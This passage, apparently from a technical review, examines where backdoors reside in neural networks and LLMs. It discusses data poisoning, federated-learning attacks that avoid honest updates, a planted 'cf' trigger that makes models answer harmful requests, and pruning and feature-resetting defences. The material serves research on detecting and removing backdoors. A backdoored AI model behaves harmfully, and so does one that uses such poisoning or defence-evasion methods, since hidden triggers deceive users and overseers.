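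EMBER is a poor test of where a backdoor sits. The trigger consists of feature values that classifiers already associate with harmless programs, and it fooled a classifier trained without poisoned samples 70% of the time. Poisoning added less than 30 percentage points. PBP brought the rate far below 70%, so it must have changed both the classifier's normal response to those features and anything the poisoning had added. On AndroZoo, the trigger fooled a clean classifier on only 0.01% of inputs, so nearly all of the effect there came from poisoning.

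But a method that doesn't search for neurons could also remove the AndroZoo backdoor. It pushes the final layer's weights away from their original values. At 2% poisoning, it lowered the attack success rate to 0.01% and kept clean accuracy at 98.6%, both better than PBP. It was much less reliable, though, and at 1% poisoning it left the attack success rate at 98.8%.

### Chosen cut-offs and the argument from stealth

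Nguyen and colleagues ranked the neurons of an EMBER classifier by backdoor sensitivity and plotted the activations of the top 20% in each layer. On triggered malware, these activations shifted from their normal values, and the shift grew from layer to layer. They chose the 20% cut-off for illustration, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the neurons carry the backdoor.

The default of marking 5% is also a setting, although the researchers varied it from 0.1% to 15%. Marking 0.1% left the backdoor in place, and marking 15% hurt clean accuracy. This sweep is closer to a measurement, but the researchers didn't try marking the same number of coordinates at random, so we can't tell whether PBP needs the coordinates with large gradients or just needs to hold enough of the network near its noisy values.

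Nguyen and colleagues explain the sweep with the argument from stealth, and conclude that a backdoor is "by design" restricted to a subset of neurons. That explanation can't be right for these two attacks, because the attackers only choose the trigger and contribute training samples, and can't control which neurons learn the trigger. If the backdoor is concentrated, that must be a result of training.

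PBP also worked on other architectures. On a small convolutional malware classifier, it lowered attack success rates from 67–100% to 1.6–4.7%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the rate after repair was at most 8.5% for three image attacks, and on VGG-19 it was at most 10.3%, with clean accuracy falling by up to almost 6 points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute PBP's success across architectures to the sparsity of backdoor gradients. They don't measure this sparsity in their own networks but cite other papers for it, much of which concerns ordinary training.

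### Backdoors in shared training

Federated learning lets many parties, called clients, train one network without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current network to some of the clients. Each of them trains it on private data and sends back the result, and the server averages the weights:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\theta_i^t$$

$S_t$ is the group of clients in round $t$, and $\theta_i^t$ are the weights that client $i$ returns. If an attacker controls one client in ten, each change they make is diluted tenfold, and the other nine clients may undo it.

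Suppose ten clients' updates are averaged, and one client, the attacker, adds 1 to a certain weight in every round. If the other nine leave the weight unchanged, it rises by 0.1 per round, for a total gain of 1 after ten rounds. If each honest client's training instead subtracts half of the weight's accumulated gain every round, the gain levels off at about 0.22, where nine subtractions of 0.11 offset the attacker's addition. Once the attacker leaves, the gain halves every round in the second case but remains in the first.

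A backdoor should therefore last longest in weights that honest clients rarely change, much as a ReLU neuron receives no gradient from clean inputs that don't activate it. In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of attacks on federated learning to such redundant neurons. They cite findings that very few coordinates account for most of the magnitude of the honest clients' combined update, so the rest of the network stays largely unchanged.

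PBP marks the coordinates with the largest gradients as likely parts of the backdoor, while Dai and colleagues expect the backdoor to lie outside the largest coordinates. Both can be right, because PBP computes its gradients from a loss that includes imitating a backdoored network. But that loss also includes the ordinary task, so some of the coordinates PBP marks are probably among the weights that matter most for clean inputs.

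Neurotoxin, an attack on federated learning, provides evidence for this view. The attacker estimates which coordinates honest training changes most and avoids changing them. Dai and colleagues tested it with one malicious client per round, starting in round 800. When the attacker avoided the top 10% of coordinates, the attack success rate reached 66.4% by round 880, more than twice the rate with ordinary poisoning.

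This explains why a backdoor survives better in some places than in others, but not why it would concentrate in a few neurons. The attacker avoided 10% of the coordinates and could still use the other 90%. The sparser the honest updates are, the more of the network is free for the backdoor. The explanation also doesn't depend on clean accuracy, since honest updates would erase a backdoor from the weights they update most whether or not anyone checked the network's accuracy.

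### Filling the redundant neurons

TrojanDam tries to keep the redundant neurons active. The server can't see the clients' data, so it collects unrelated images and trains the network on them before each round. Some of these images, the flood data, get random labels and fresh random noise every time. The others, the shadow data, stand in for the real task and get the labels the current network assigns them. The server changes only about 15% of the weights, choosing the convolutional filters whose gradient on both sets together differs most from their gradient on the shadow data alone.

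Honest clients then start from a network in which these filters are active, so their updates counteract the attacker's changes. The server also limits the size of every client's update.

Dai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker joined in round 430 and stayed for 100 rounds in the two attacks that optimise the trigger, and for 600 rounds in the others. All four attacks in the table were designed for federated learning. The network without TrojanDam still had the limit on update size.

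| Attack | Trigger | ASR without TrojanDam | ASR with TrojanDam | Clean accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | pattern mixed into the image | 79.5% | 10.0% | 91.0% → 87.9% |
| Neurotoxin | natural feature of the scene | 64.4% | 14.9% | 90.3% → 89.4% |
| Chameleon | pattern mixed into the image | 78.9% | 22.6% | 90.1% → 89.3% |
| CerP | optimised during the attack | 79.1% | 30.8% | 90.2% → 87.3% |
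| PFedBA | optimised during the attack | 97.5% | 36.0% | 87.2% → 86.6% |

With ten classes, random guessing would produce the target class 10% of the time. The defence also lowered the success rate of a Neurotoxin attack on other architectures, from 68.2% to 0.2% on ResNet-34 and from 92.8% to 0.5% on VGG-16.

TrojanDam mostly delays a persistent attacker rather than stopping one. The attack success rate reached 35% after 588 rounds with 200 flood images, and after 2,104 rounds with 800. Adding flood images also lowered clean accuracy, from 90.2% without an attack to 89.0% with 200 images and 86.7% with 800. This fits the idea of spare capacity, because random associations do little harm until they start to displace what the clean task needs.

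Dai and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence, worked out which 15% of the weights the server was protecting, and trained the backdoor into the others. After 500 rounds, the attack success rate was only 19.7%. The researchers take this to mean that the protected filters were the redundant ones and that honest updates counteracted the backdoor everywhere else. If so, a backdoor can last in fewer places than the Neurotoxin result suggests. But changing 15% of the weights also changes how clients train the other 85%, so the defence may have disrupted the attack there too. A test with a random 15% would help distinguish these explanations.

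Even the favourable reading probably concerns up to 15% of the weights, not of the neurons. Dai and colleagues write about neurons, but they count as many as 140,000 active ones in a ResNet-18, which has only 4,800 channels, so they must be counting individual weights.

They also measured how extra associations affect the gradient. Outside federated learning, they trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, another on unrelated images with random labels, and a third on a mixture of the two, then computed each network's gradient on the same CIFAR-10 images. Most coordinates were below 0.01 in the first two networks. Training on the mixture cut the number of coordinates below 0.0005 by more than half and produced hundreds as large as 0.07.

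If a backdoor resembles these random associations, as Dai and colleagues assume, then learning one might leave fewer gradient coordinates near zero than clean training does. But this measurement doesn't show whether the gradient became less sparse, because doubling every coordinate would also leave fewer near zero without changing the share held by the largest ones. The random labels also kept changing, unlike a real backdoor's target, so the network could never finish learning them.

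### What unlearning changes

The redundancy account suggests that the clean task and the backdoor use different neurons. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, found signs of the opposite. They made backdoored networks unlearn clean images, as in RNP, and separately made them unlearn triggered ones. For each neuron $k$ in layer $l$, they added up how far its weights had moved:

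$$\mathrm{NWC}_k^{(l)} = \sum_i \big|\theta_{\mathrm{ul},ki}^{(l)} - \theta_{\mathrm{bd},ki}^{(l)}\big|$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{bd}}$ holds the weights before unlearning and $\theta_{\mathrm{ul}}$ the weights after it. In the last convolutional layer of a network similar to ResNet-18, the neurons that changed most when the network unlearned clean images also tended to change most when it unlearned triggered ones. The correlation appeared with the BadNets patch and with three attacks that use less visible triggers.

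If each task had its own neurons, the correlation should be weak or negative. Lin and colleagues attribute the correlation to changes in activations. Unlearning triggered images lowers the backdoor neurons' response to the trigger, while unlearning clean images raises it, which overwhelms the neurons that give the right answer. The backdoor neurons change a lot in both cases, but in opposite directions. The correlation might also arise because some neurons change more than others under any kind of training. Comparing the unlearning of two ordinary classes in a clean network would show how much of the correlation is specific to backdoors.

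The defence built on this finding supports the idea that the backdoor and clean inputs share neurons. Lin and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they changed during clean unlearning, then set weights in the highest-ranked ones to zero until the attack success rate was 0.05% or less. Zeroing all the weights of these neurons reduced clean accuracy to between 70% and 76% for the four attacks they tested. Zeroing only the weights that had changed most left it between 81% and 83%, about 10 points below the original accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had stopped a BadNets patch by removing two neurons, with almost no loss of accuracy. Their threshold was looser, since they accepted any attack success rate below 10%, but the difference in accuracy loss is so large that the unlearning ranking must include many neurons that clean inputs need.

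Fine-tuning then repaired the damage. To keep the backdoor from returning, Lin and colleagues added a penalty on the length of the gradient:

$$L_{\mathrm{ft}} = L_{\mathrm{ce}} + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla L_{\mathrm{ce}}\rVert_2$$

By default, the method zeroes 70% of the weights in 15% of the neurons, then fine-tunes the network with a penalty. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 2.2% and raised average clean accuracy slightly, from 91.3% to 91.7%. For a blended attack, fine-tuning without the penalty brought the success rate back up to 6.4%, compared with 2.6% with it. The method worked less well when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, perhaps because the backdoor neurons' weights then change less during unlearning.

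Lin and colleagues' reason for the penalty was that, when they began unlearning on clean images, neurons in the backdoored networks had larger gradients than those in a clean network. This comparison has the control that PBP lacks, but it measures only size, and a gradient can double in length without becoming sparser. The researchers report larger gradients across the layer, which suggests that the backdoor affects many of its neurons rather than a few.

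### Comparing with a clean task

Gradient sparsity can be evidence of a concentrated backdoor only if the backdoor's gradient is sparser than an ordinary task's. Engineers already exploit gradient sparsity in ordinary training. When several machines train a network together, each sends only the largest coordinates of its gradient to save time. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) traces this practice to 2015, and *Regularized Top-k* (2025) calls selecting the $k$ largest coordinates the classical method.

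In *Understanding Top-k Sparsification in Distributed Deep Learning*, Shi, Chu and colleagues (2019) examined gradients from six networks with no backdoor: a plain feed-forward network, three convolutional networks, and two recurrent networks for text and speech. In all of them, most gradient coordinates were close to zero. Sending only the largest 0.1% between machines trained the convolutional networks almost as well as sending all of them, while training with a random 0.1% was much slower and failed on ImageNet.

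It would be easy to conclude that 99.9% of the coordinates don't matter, but each machine stores what it leaves out and adds it to the next gradient. A small coordinate that keeps pointing the same way eventually grows large enough to send. Shi and colleagues also proved that for bell-shaped gradients of the kind they observed, the largest coordinates satisfy

$$S_k(g) \ge 1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)^2$$

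where $d$ is the number of weights. For the top 0.1%, this guarantees only 0.2% of the squared length. The true share may be much higher, but neither the bound nor the success of the method shows that most of the length sits in a tiny set of weights.

Most comparisons that involve backdoors don't measure sparsity. *BackdoorBench* (2024), for example, reports that poisoned samples produce significantly larger gradients than clean ones during training. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the premise that a small group of weights is far more sensitive to the backdoor than the rest. That premise needs testing, and a test would have to compare this group with the equivalent group for a clean task.

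The closest thing to such a test comes from Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and fine-tuned its image part with and without a backdoor. Subtracting the original weights from the clean fine-tuned ones gives the change due to the clean task. Subtracting the clean fine-tuned weights from the backdoored ones gives what they call the backdoor vector. They compared the two with the Hoyer measure, which for a list $x$ of $d$ numbers is

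$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt d - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length. The measure is 0 when all the numbers have the same nonzero magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. A long list of normally distributed numbers scores about 0.20, and the gradient with ten coordinates of 1 and 990 of 0.02 scores 0.73.

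| Weight change | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task | 0.327 | 0.319 | 0.323 |
| Backdoor, BadNets patch | 0.330 | 0.324 | 0.325 |
| Backdoor, patch optimised against the original model | 0.333 | 0.326 | 0.327 |

The backdoor's changes were sparser in every case, but by at most 0.007. On this measure, a backdoor is about as spread out over the weights as an ordinary task.

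The subtraction may hide a sparse change caused by the backdoor. Training is partly random, so even two clean runs would end with different weights. If those random differences are spread across the whole network, they could obscure the backdoor's effect. Subtracting one clean run from another would show how much of the backdoor vector is noise.

To strengthen the attack, Pawlak and colleagues subtracted several clean networks from the same backdoored one and kept only the weights for which every difference had the same sign. This removes many of the accidental differences. After they averaged the network with clean ones, the filtered backdoor was usually stronger than the unfiltered version, and keeping an equally large random set of weights didn't work as well. So the backdoor doesn't need every weight that changed, though a clean task might tolerate the same filtering. The filtered vectors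 scored between 0.52 and 0.55 on the Hoyer measure, but setting weights to zero raises the score by itself.

These are also changes in weights, added up over the whole of fine-tuning, and not gradients at a single step. The architectures covered so far leave the comparison incomplete:

| Network | Measurement | Clean task | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks (Shi and colleagues) | distribution of gradient coordinates | most near zero | not tested |
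| Malware classifiers (Nguyen and colleagues) | none of sparsity | not measured | not measured |
| Network similar to ResNet-18 (Lin and colleagues) | gradient length per neuron | smaller | larger |
| CLIP image model (Pawlak and colleagues) | sparsity of weight changes | 0.319–0.327 | 0.324–0.333 |

Researchers could test this directly by training pairs of networks on the same data, one with a backdoor and the other with an equally rare ordinary task, such as recognising a new class that makes up 1% of the images. They could then compare $S_k$ for the two tasks at the same stage of training, and count how many neurons the largest coordinates belong to. If $S_k$ were no higher for the backdoor than for the rare class, the backdoor's sparse gradients would be a normal feature of learning something uncommon, and stealth would not be needed to explain them.

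## Transformers: backdoors in language models and vision models

Large language models use a design called the transformer, in which every layer reads from and adds to one shared list of numbers. A backdoor in a transformer can be compact without being confined to a few neurons.

### The parts that can carry a backdoor

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each position in the text it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

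$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l$$

The attention part consists of heads. Each head computes how relevant the earlier positions are to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. If a trigger consists of several words, heads have to bring those words together at one position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. In most current models it computes

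$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\phi(xW_{\mathrm{gate}})\odot xW_{\mathrm{in}}\big)W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The numbers inside the large brackets are the MLP's hidden neurons, the closest counterpart to the neurons of earlier sections.

A backdoor could use any of these parts. Attention heads could combine information from the parts of the trigger, MLP neurons could detect it, and the residual stream could carry the result to a later layer that produces the attacker's output.

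### Directions instead of neurons

Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, and the trigger moves it by a distance of 8 in the direction $v$, whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. A later layer detects the trigger by computing $v\cdot x$, which rises by 8. Each single number changes by only 0.125, so setting 41 of them (1%) to zero would remove about 1% of the signal. But a defender who knows $v$ can compute

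$$x' = x-(v\cdot x)\,v$$

which removes the whole signal and leaves the other 4,095 directions alone. A count of neurons would describe this backdoor as completely distributed, and a count of directions would find one.

There is little reason to expect a signal in the residual stream to line up with individual coordinates. Layers read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, so rotating the stream's axes and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the outputs unchanged, once the scale factors used for normalisation are merged into the matrices. Individual neurons do matter inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The argument from stealth assumes that clean inputs vary least along single neurons, which is even less natural for the residual stream than for a convolutional layer.

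Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. For an activation $r$, it computes

$$z = \phi\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(r-b)\big), \qquad \hat r = b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each feature $j$ has a strength $z_j$ and a direction $d_j$. There are usually many more features than numbers in $r$, but training keeps nearly all of the strengths at zero for any given input. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature responds to only one.

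### How SafeSeek finds a circuit

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, searched for backdoors among a model's neurons. They call a set of components that produces a certain behaviour a circuit. They used two models with about eight billion weights each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and planted three kinds of backdoor:

- A fixed phrase at the start of a request makes the model refuse to answer.
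- The letters "cf" anywhere in a harmful request make the model comply.
- Rewriting a news item as poetry makes the model give it the wrong topic label.

They define a neuron broadly, as any output of a weight matrix in either the attention part or the MLP. If they included all seven matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers, the model has about 1.4 million neurons by this definition.

The search gives every unit two masks, each either 0 or 1. The clean masks $m^c$ define a network that should behave normally with or without the trigger. The backdoor masks $m^b$ define a circuit that should produce the attacker's output on triggered inputs and should not reproduce the model's normal answers on clean ones. With the constants that the researchers used, the objective is roughly

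$$\min_{m^c,\,m^b}\; L_{\mathrm{clean}}(m^c)+L_{\mathrm{backdoor}}(m^b)+\sum_u\big[m^c_u m^b_u+0.5\,(1-m^c_u)+5\,m^b_u\big]$$

The sum runs over all units $u$. It penalises overlap between the two networks, units missing from the clean network, and units present in the circuit. A mask of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so the method stores a continuous value for each mask, rounds it when running the model, and ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. The search used 100 examples.

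The circuit for the refusal backdoor left out 98.3% of Llama's units and 93.2% of Qwen's, but still gave the attacker's output on every triggered input. The table shows the size of the circuits, the share of units missing from the clean network, and the attack success rate (ASR) before and after removing those units. "Other data" means a dataset the researchers had not used to plant the backdoor. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

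| Model and backdoor | Units in circuit | Units removed | ASR | ASR, other data | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 1.7% | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% | 72.5% → 72.0% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 1.7% | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 72.6% → 70.9% |
| Llama, wrong labels | 8.9% | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 73.8% → 73.3% |
| Qwen, refusal | 6.8% | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 80.3% → 86.3% |
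| Qwen, harmful answers | 3.2% | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 86.1% → 82.8% |
| Qwen, wrong labels | 1.2% | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% | 88.9% → 86.5% |

Removing less than half a percent of the units disabled or greatly weakened every backdoor, with little loss in mathematical performance. But by the count above, 0.42% of Llama's units is still about 5,800, compared with two of 4,810 neurons for the easiest attacks on ResNet-18.

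The results don't clearly support the idea that complex triggers need more neurons. Poetry is a far more abstract trigger than "cf", but stopping it didn't require removing more neurons on average. The removal was less complete in Llama, where the attack still worked on 15% to 30% of poems. The poetry backdoor had the largest circuit of the three backdoors in Llama and the smallest in Qwen.

### Two different sets of neurons

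In Llama, nearly the entire circuit for the refusal backdoor is also part of the clean network. According to Yu and colleagues' figures, the circuit makes up 1.7% of the model, and the units it shares with the clean network make up 1.70%. Allowing for rounding, at most about an eighth of the 0.42% that the researchers removed can belong to the circuit. These figures contradict the paper, which treats the circuit and the removed units as the same thing and concludes that backdoor circuits are "orthogonal" to normal abilities.

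The objective favored separating the circuit from the clean network. Keeping a circuit unit in the clean network added a penalty of 1 for overlap, while removing it added only 0.5. Most of the units stayed anyway, probably because the network uses them to process clean inputs, though the search may also have stopped too early.

Removing units outside the circuit can stop the backdoor. The researchers tested the circuit with everything else switched off, which shows only that the circuit is enough to produce the backdoor's output. The complete model may produce the same output by another route, and that route may depend on the removed units. The researchers also found more than one way to stop the refusal backdoor in Llama. Removing 3.6% of the attention heads (37 of 1,024) lowered its success rate to 6.6%.

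A search over more than a million masks can create behaviour as well as find it, because choosing which units to keep is a form of training. In both models, the circuit for harmful answers succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, more often than the backdoored model it came from. Running the same search on a model without a backdoor would show how much of a circuit's success comes from the search.

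Yu and colleagues planted their backdoors with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to each weight matrix. In their setup, the addition could change a matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions, although each direction could involve every neuron in that output. LoRA therefore limited the backdoors to a small number of directions, whatever the attacker did to hide them.

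### Gaperon's language switch

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study directions in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Gaperon's developers had planted two harmless backdoors during the original training. One sequence of Latin-looking words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

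Two earlier studies traced how this works. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that the triggers mostly use attention heads that already encode the language of the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) followed the French trigger through the eight-billion-weight model. Early heads combine the trigger's tokens at its last position. The signal then travels through the middle layers in directions that ordinary tests for language don't detect, and the last MLP turns it into a preference for French words.

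The two findings are consistent if the backdoor shares heads with normal language processing but uses different directions. The backdoor could then avoid disturbing how the model processes clean inputs without having its own components, so stealth would not be a reason to expect separate neurons.

Antoun and colleagues wanted to know which features merely detect the trigger and which control the behaviour. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream and on the contributions of the attention and MLP parts. Then they tested the features in three ways:

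1. To measure detection, they compared a feature's activity on triggered prompts with its activity on translation requests and ordinary training text. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it). A perfect detector scores 1.
2. To test suppression, they set selected features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched language.
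3. To test induction, they added a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger and counted how often the model switched.

The translation requests are a useful control, because a feature that responds to any request for French would otherwise look like a trigger detector.

In layer 15 of the larger model, the residual stream, attention and MLP all had features that detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.0, but almost all the control over the output language was in the residual stream. Adding a residual feature made the model continue in French on 89% of prompts without a trigger, while adding an attention or MLP feature did so on at most 2%. In the same autoencoder, setting the selected residual features to zero lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. A similar test for German lowered the rate from 92% to zero. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly,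 but removing the selected attention features had no effect on the language switch.

Attention heads and MLPs still play a part in the backdoor, because everything in the residual stream except the original tokens comes from them. The stream in layer 15 contains what all earlier layers added, while an attention feature in layer 15 covers only that layer's contribution. By then, the signal is already in the stream, and one layer's attention may only be responding to it.

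Near the end of the model, features follow the output instead. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from such prompts, which gives an F1 of 32%. Removing the selected features there raised the rate of French from 71% to 77%. Earlier layers had already determined that the output would be French, and these features reflected that.

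### What this means for removing units that respond to the trigger

Trigger-activated change (TAC) and F1 both measure how a unit responds to the trigger. In Gaperon, a unit could have the highest possible F1 and removing it could still fail to disable the backdoor, as with neuron 2 in the three-neuron example at the start. A defender should therefore rank units by what happens after changing them. In the convolutional networks that Xu and Koffas tested, however, pruning by TAC removed the backdoors, so the units that respond to the trigger may more often be the ones that control the backdoor in those networks.

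Removing features can also stop a backdoor even when none of those features can induce its behavior. In the larger model's layer-by-layer tests, removing German features stopped the backdoor, but no German feature produced German on more than 1% of prompts without a trigger. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for a single direction to produce it. That can't be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder trained on text without triggers had a German feature that produced German on 93% of prompts. Perhaps the features from the layer-by-layer tests carried the trigger's signal, while the autoencoder's feature represented German itself.

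The strongest results also depended on knowing the trigger. The researchers trained the best autoencoders on data in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. When they trained on data with the natural rate of about 0.02%, the best removal in layer 15 reduced German output by only 5 percentage points, compared with 92 for the enriched data. Without any triggers in the data, the autoencoders that steered best rebuilt the activations so poorly that the backdoor mostly stopped working before anyone removed a feature. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would find it hard to repeat this analysis.

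### Damping neurons that change with the trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) selects neurons by their response, and its method, DeCNIP, works surprisingly well. The paper tests backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. DeCNIP first looks for a substitute trigger, starting with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swapping tokens to make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones.

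DeCNIP then records the average activations in each MLP on harmful requests with the substitute trigger, $A_{\mathrm{trig}}$. It compares them with $A_{\mathrm{normal}}$, the mean of the averages for harmless requests and for harmful requests without the trigger. A neuron with positive values counts as critical if

$$A_{\mathrm{trig}}-A_{\mathrm{normal}}>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\mathrm{trig}}-A_{\mathrm{normal}}}{A_{\mathrm{normal}}}>\lambda$$

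In two of the three weight matrices, a neuron also counts as critical if its sign flips and it changes by more than $\eta$. The defence multiplies the weights of critical neurons by a small factor instead of deleting them.

Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP lowered the average success rate of the attackers' original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%, and that of the substitute triggers from 65.5% to 2.9%. The best of the seven rival defences, a form of fine-tuning, left a success rate of 22.6%. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, DeCNIP lowered the average from 56.5% to 7.3%.

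Li and colleagues changed only about 0.1% of the neurons, but they chose $\eta$ and $\lambda$ for each model to keep that share in a reasonable range. The figure therefore reflects their choice of settings and is weak evidence of the backdoor's size.

Although the intervention may be concentrated in 0.1% of the neurons, those neurons also seem to matter for ordinary tasks. When the researchers reduced them almost to zero, the models' scores for coding and conversation collapsed. For this reason they recommend scaling them by a factor of 0.1, although their list of settings gives 0.01.

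The selection rule could explain this. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 when the model is about to answer a request and 0 when it is about to refuse. Its normal value is 2, the average of 4 for harmless requests and 0 for harmful ones. With the trigger, the model answers the harmful requests too, so the neuron's value is 4. This rise of 2 exceeds the thresholds for Llama-2 ($\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$), so DeCNIP would damp the neuron even though it has a role in every ordinary answer. Li and colleagues did observe that, in later layers, activations on triggered harmful requests come to resemble those on harmless requests.

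The substitute triggers are mostly garbled strings that don't resemble the originals. The search for them is based on a method for finding strings that make ordinary models comply with harmful requests, so some of them might work without any backdoor. Still, damping the neurons found with the substitutes also stopped the original triggers, perhaps because any string that makes a model skip its refusal has to affect some of the same neurons. Wang, Yao and colleagues had a worse result with one of their face networks, where pruning neurons found with a reconstructed trigger left the original working on 87% of images.

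### The trigger, the weights and their interaction

A backdoor needs both a trigger and altered weights. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measured how much each contributes alone and how much depends on having both. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. In each case they recorded the margin $g$, which is the score of the attacker's label minus the score of the original one. The interaction is

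$$I = \big(g_{\text{backdoored, triggered}}-g_{\text{backdoored, clean}}\big)-\big(g_{\text{clean, triggered}}-g_{\text{clean, clean}}\big)$$

where the first word in each label describes the model and the second describes the input. With a natural phrase as the trigger, the margin rose by 18.7 in total. Adding the trigger to the clean model's input raised it by 0.5, and using the backdoored model on clean inputs raised it by almost nothing. The remaining 18.2, or 97%, was interaction. For a rare word and a sentence style, the interaction accounted for 87% and 89%.

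Any working backdoor should have a high interaction share. If the weights alone moved the margin much, clean accuracy would suffer, and if the trigger alone did, the attacker wouldn't need a backdoor. Stealth therefore explains why the interaction between weights and trigger dominates, but that interaction could come from one feature or from thousands.

Zeng and colleagues next used sparse autoencoders to find the features behind the shift. They multiplied each feature's activation by how much its direction favours the attacker's label over the original one, and kept the 60 features whose product changed most. They sorted these features into four types. One example of each type is shown below with its average activations.

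| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, clean input | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Only the interaction feature behaves like the classic backdoor neuron, which is silent until the trigger appears. Pruning the mixed feature would stop its extra activity on triggered inputs but would also remove its normal value of about 28. The suppressed feature is an even bigger problem for pruning, because the backdoor works partly by switching it off, so a defender would have to restore it.

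### Why the defences disagree

The mix of feature types depended on whether the attacker had changed the labels of the poisoned examples. With changed labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 features were interaction features and 9 to 13 were mixed. In clean-label attacks, where the labels stay correct, 10 to 16 were interaction features and 23 to 26 were mixed. These counts, from Gemma-2-9B-IT on a dataset of news topics, fit the suggestion in *Temporal Poisoning* that correct labels tend to push a backdoor into neurons that clean inputs already use. The total of 60 was fixed in advance, so the counts don't measure the backdoor's size.

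Zeng and colleagues use this difference to explain why defences for language models work against some attacks and fail against others. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found these average attack success rates:

| Defence | Attacks with changed labels | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | about 90% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | about 90% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |

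On their account, BEEAR and CRoW assume that the trigger produces a separate internal signal, an assumption that fits interaction features well. RepGuard and DeCE reshape the model's internal representations more broadly, which suits a backdoor mixed with normal behaviour but misses sharp interaction features.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mostly correlational. If the number of interaction features determined how well BEEAR works, BEEAR should work better against clean-label attacks that have more of these features. On the news dataset, the clean-label attack with a style trigger had 16 interaction features and the one with a rare word had 10, but their success rates after BEEAR were nearly the same, at 92.6% and 91.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the feature counts are from Gemma and the success rates are from Llama.

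A second experiment tested the features more directly. The researchers selected features whose activations on suspicious inputs differed most from those on a small clean set, without using the trigger or the target label. While the model was running, they reset those features to reference values from another model. Using the publicly available base model as the reference lowered the average attack success rate on Llama to at most 8.1% for attacks with changed labels and 9.6% for clean-label attacks. The method worked less well on a dataset of harmful requests, where a style trigger in Gemma still succeeded 28% of the time. Using a clean fine-tuned model as the reference lowered this to 15%. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than 3 points, and by about 4 at most.

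Resetting can succeed where pruning would fail because it can bring a mixed feature back from 53 to 28, or a suppressed one from 0 to 15. The same method worked on both kinds of attack, which supports the claim that the features matter to the backdoor. But resetting needs a trustworthy reference model, and the researchers report results for the settings that gave the best success rate with little loss of accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the settings that way.

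### Unlearning one trigger and losing others

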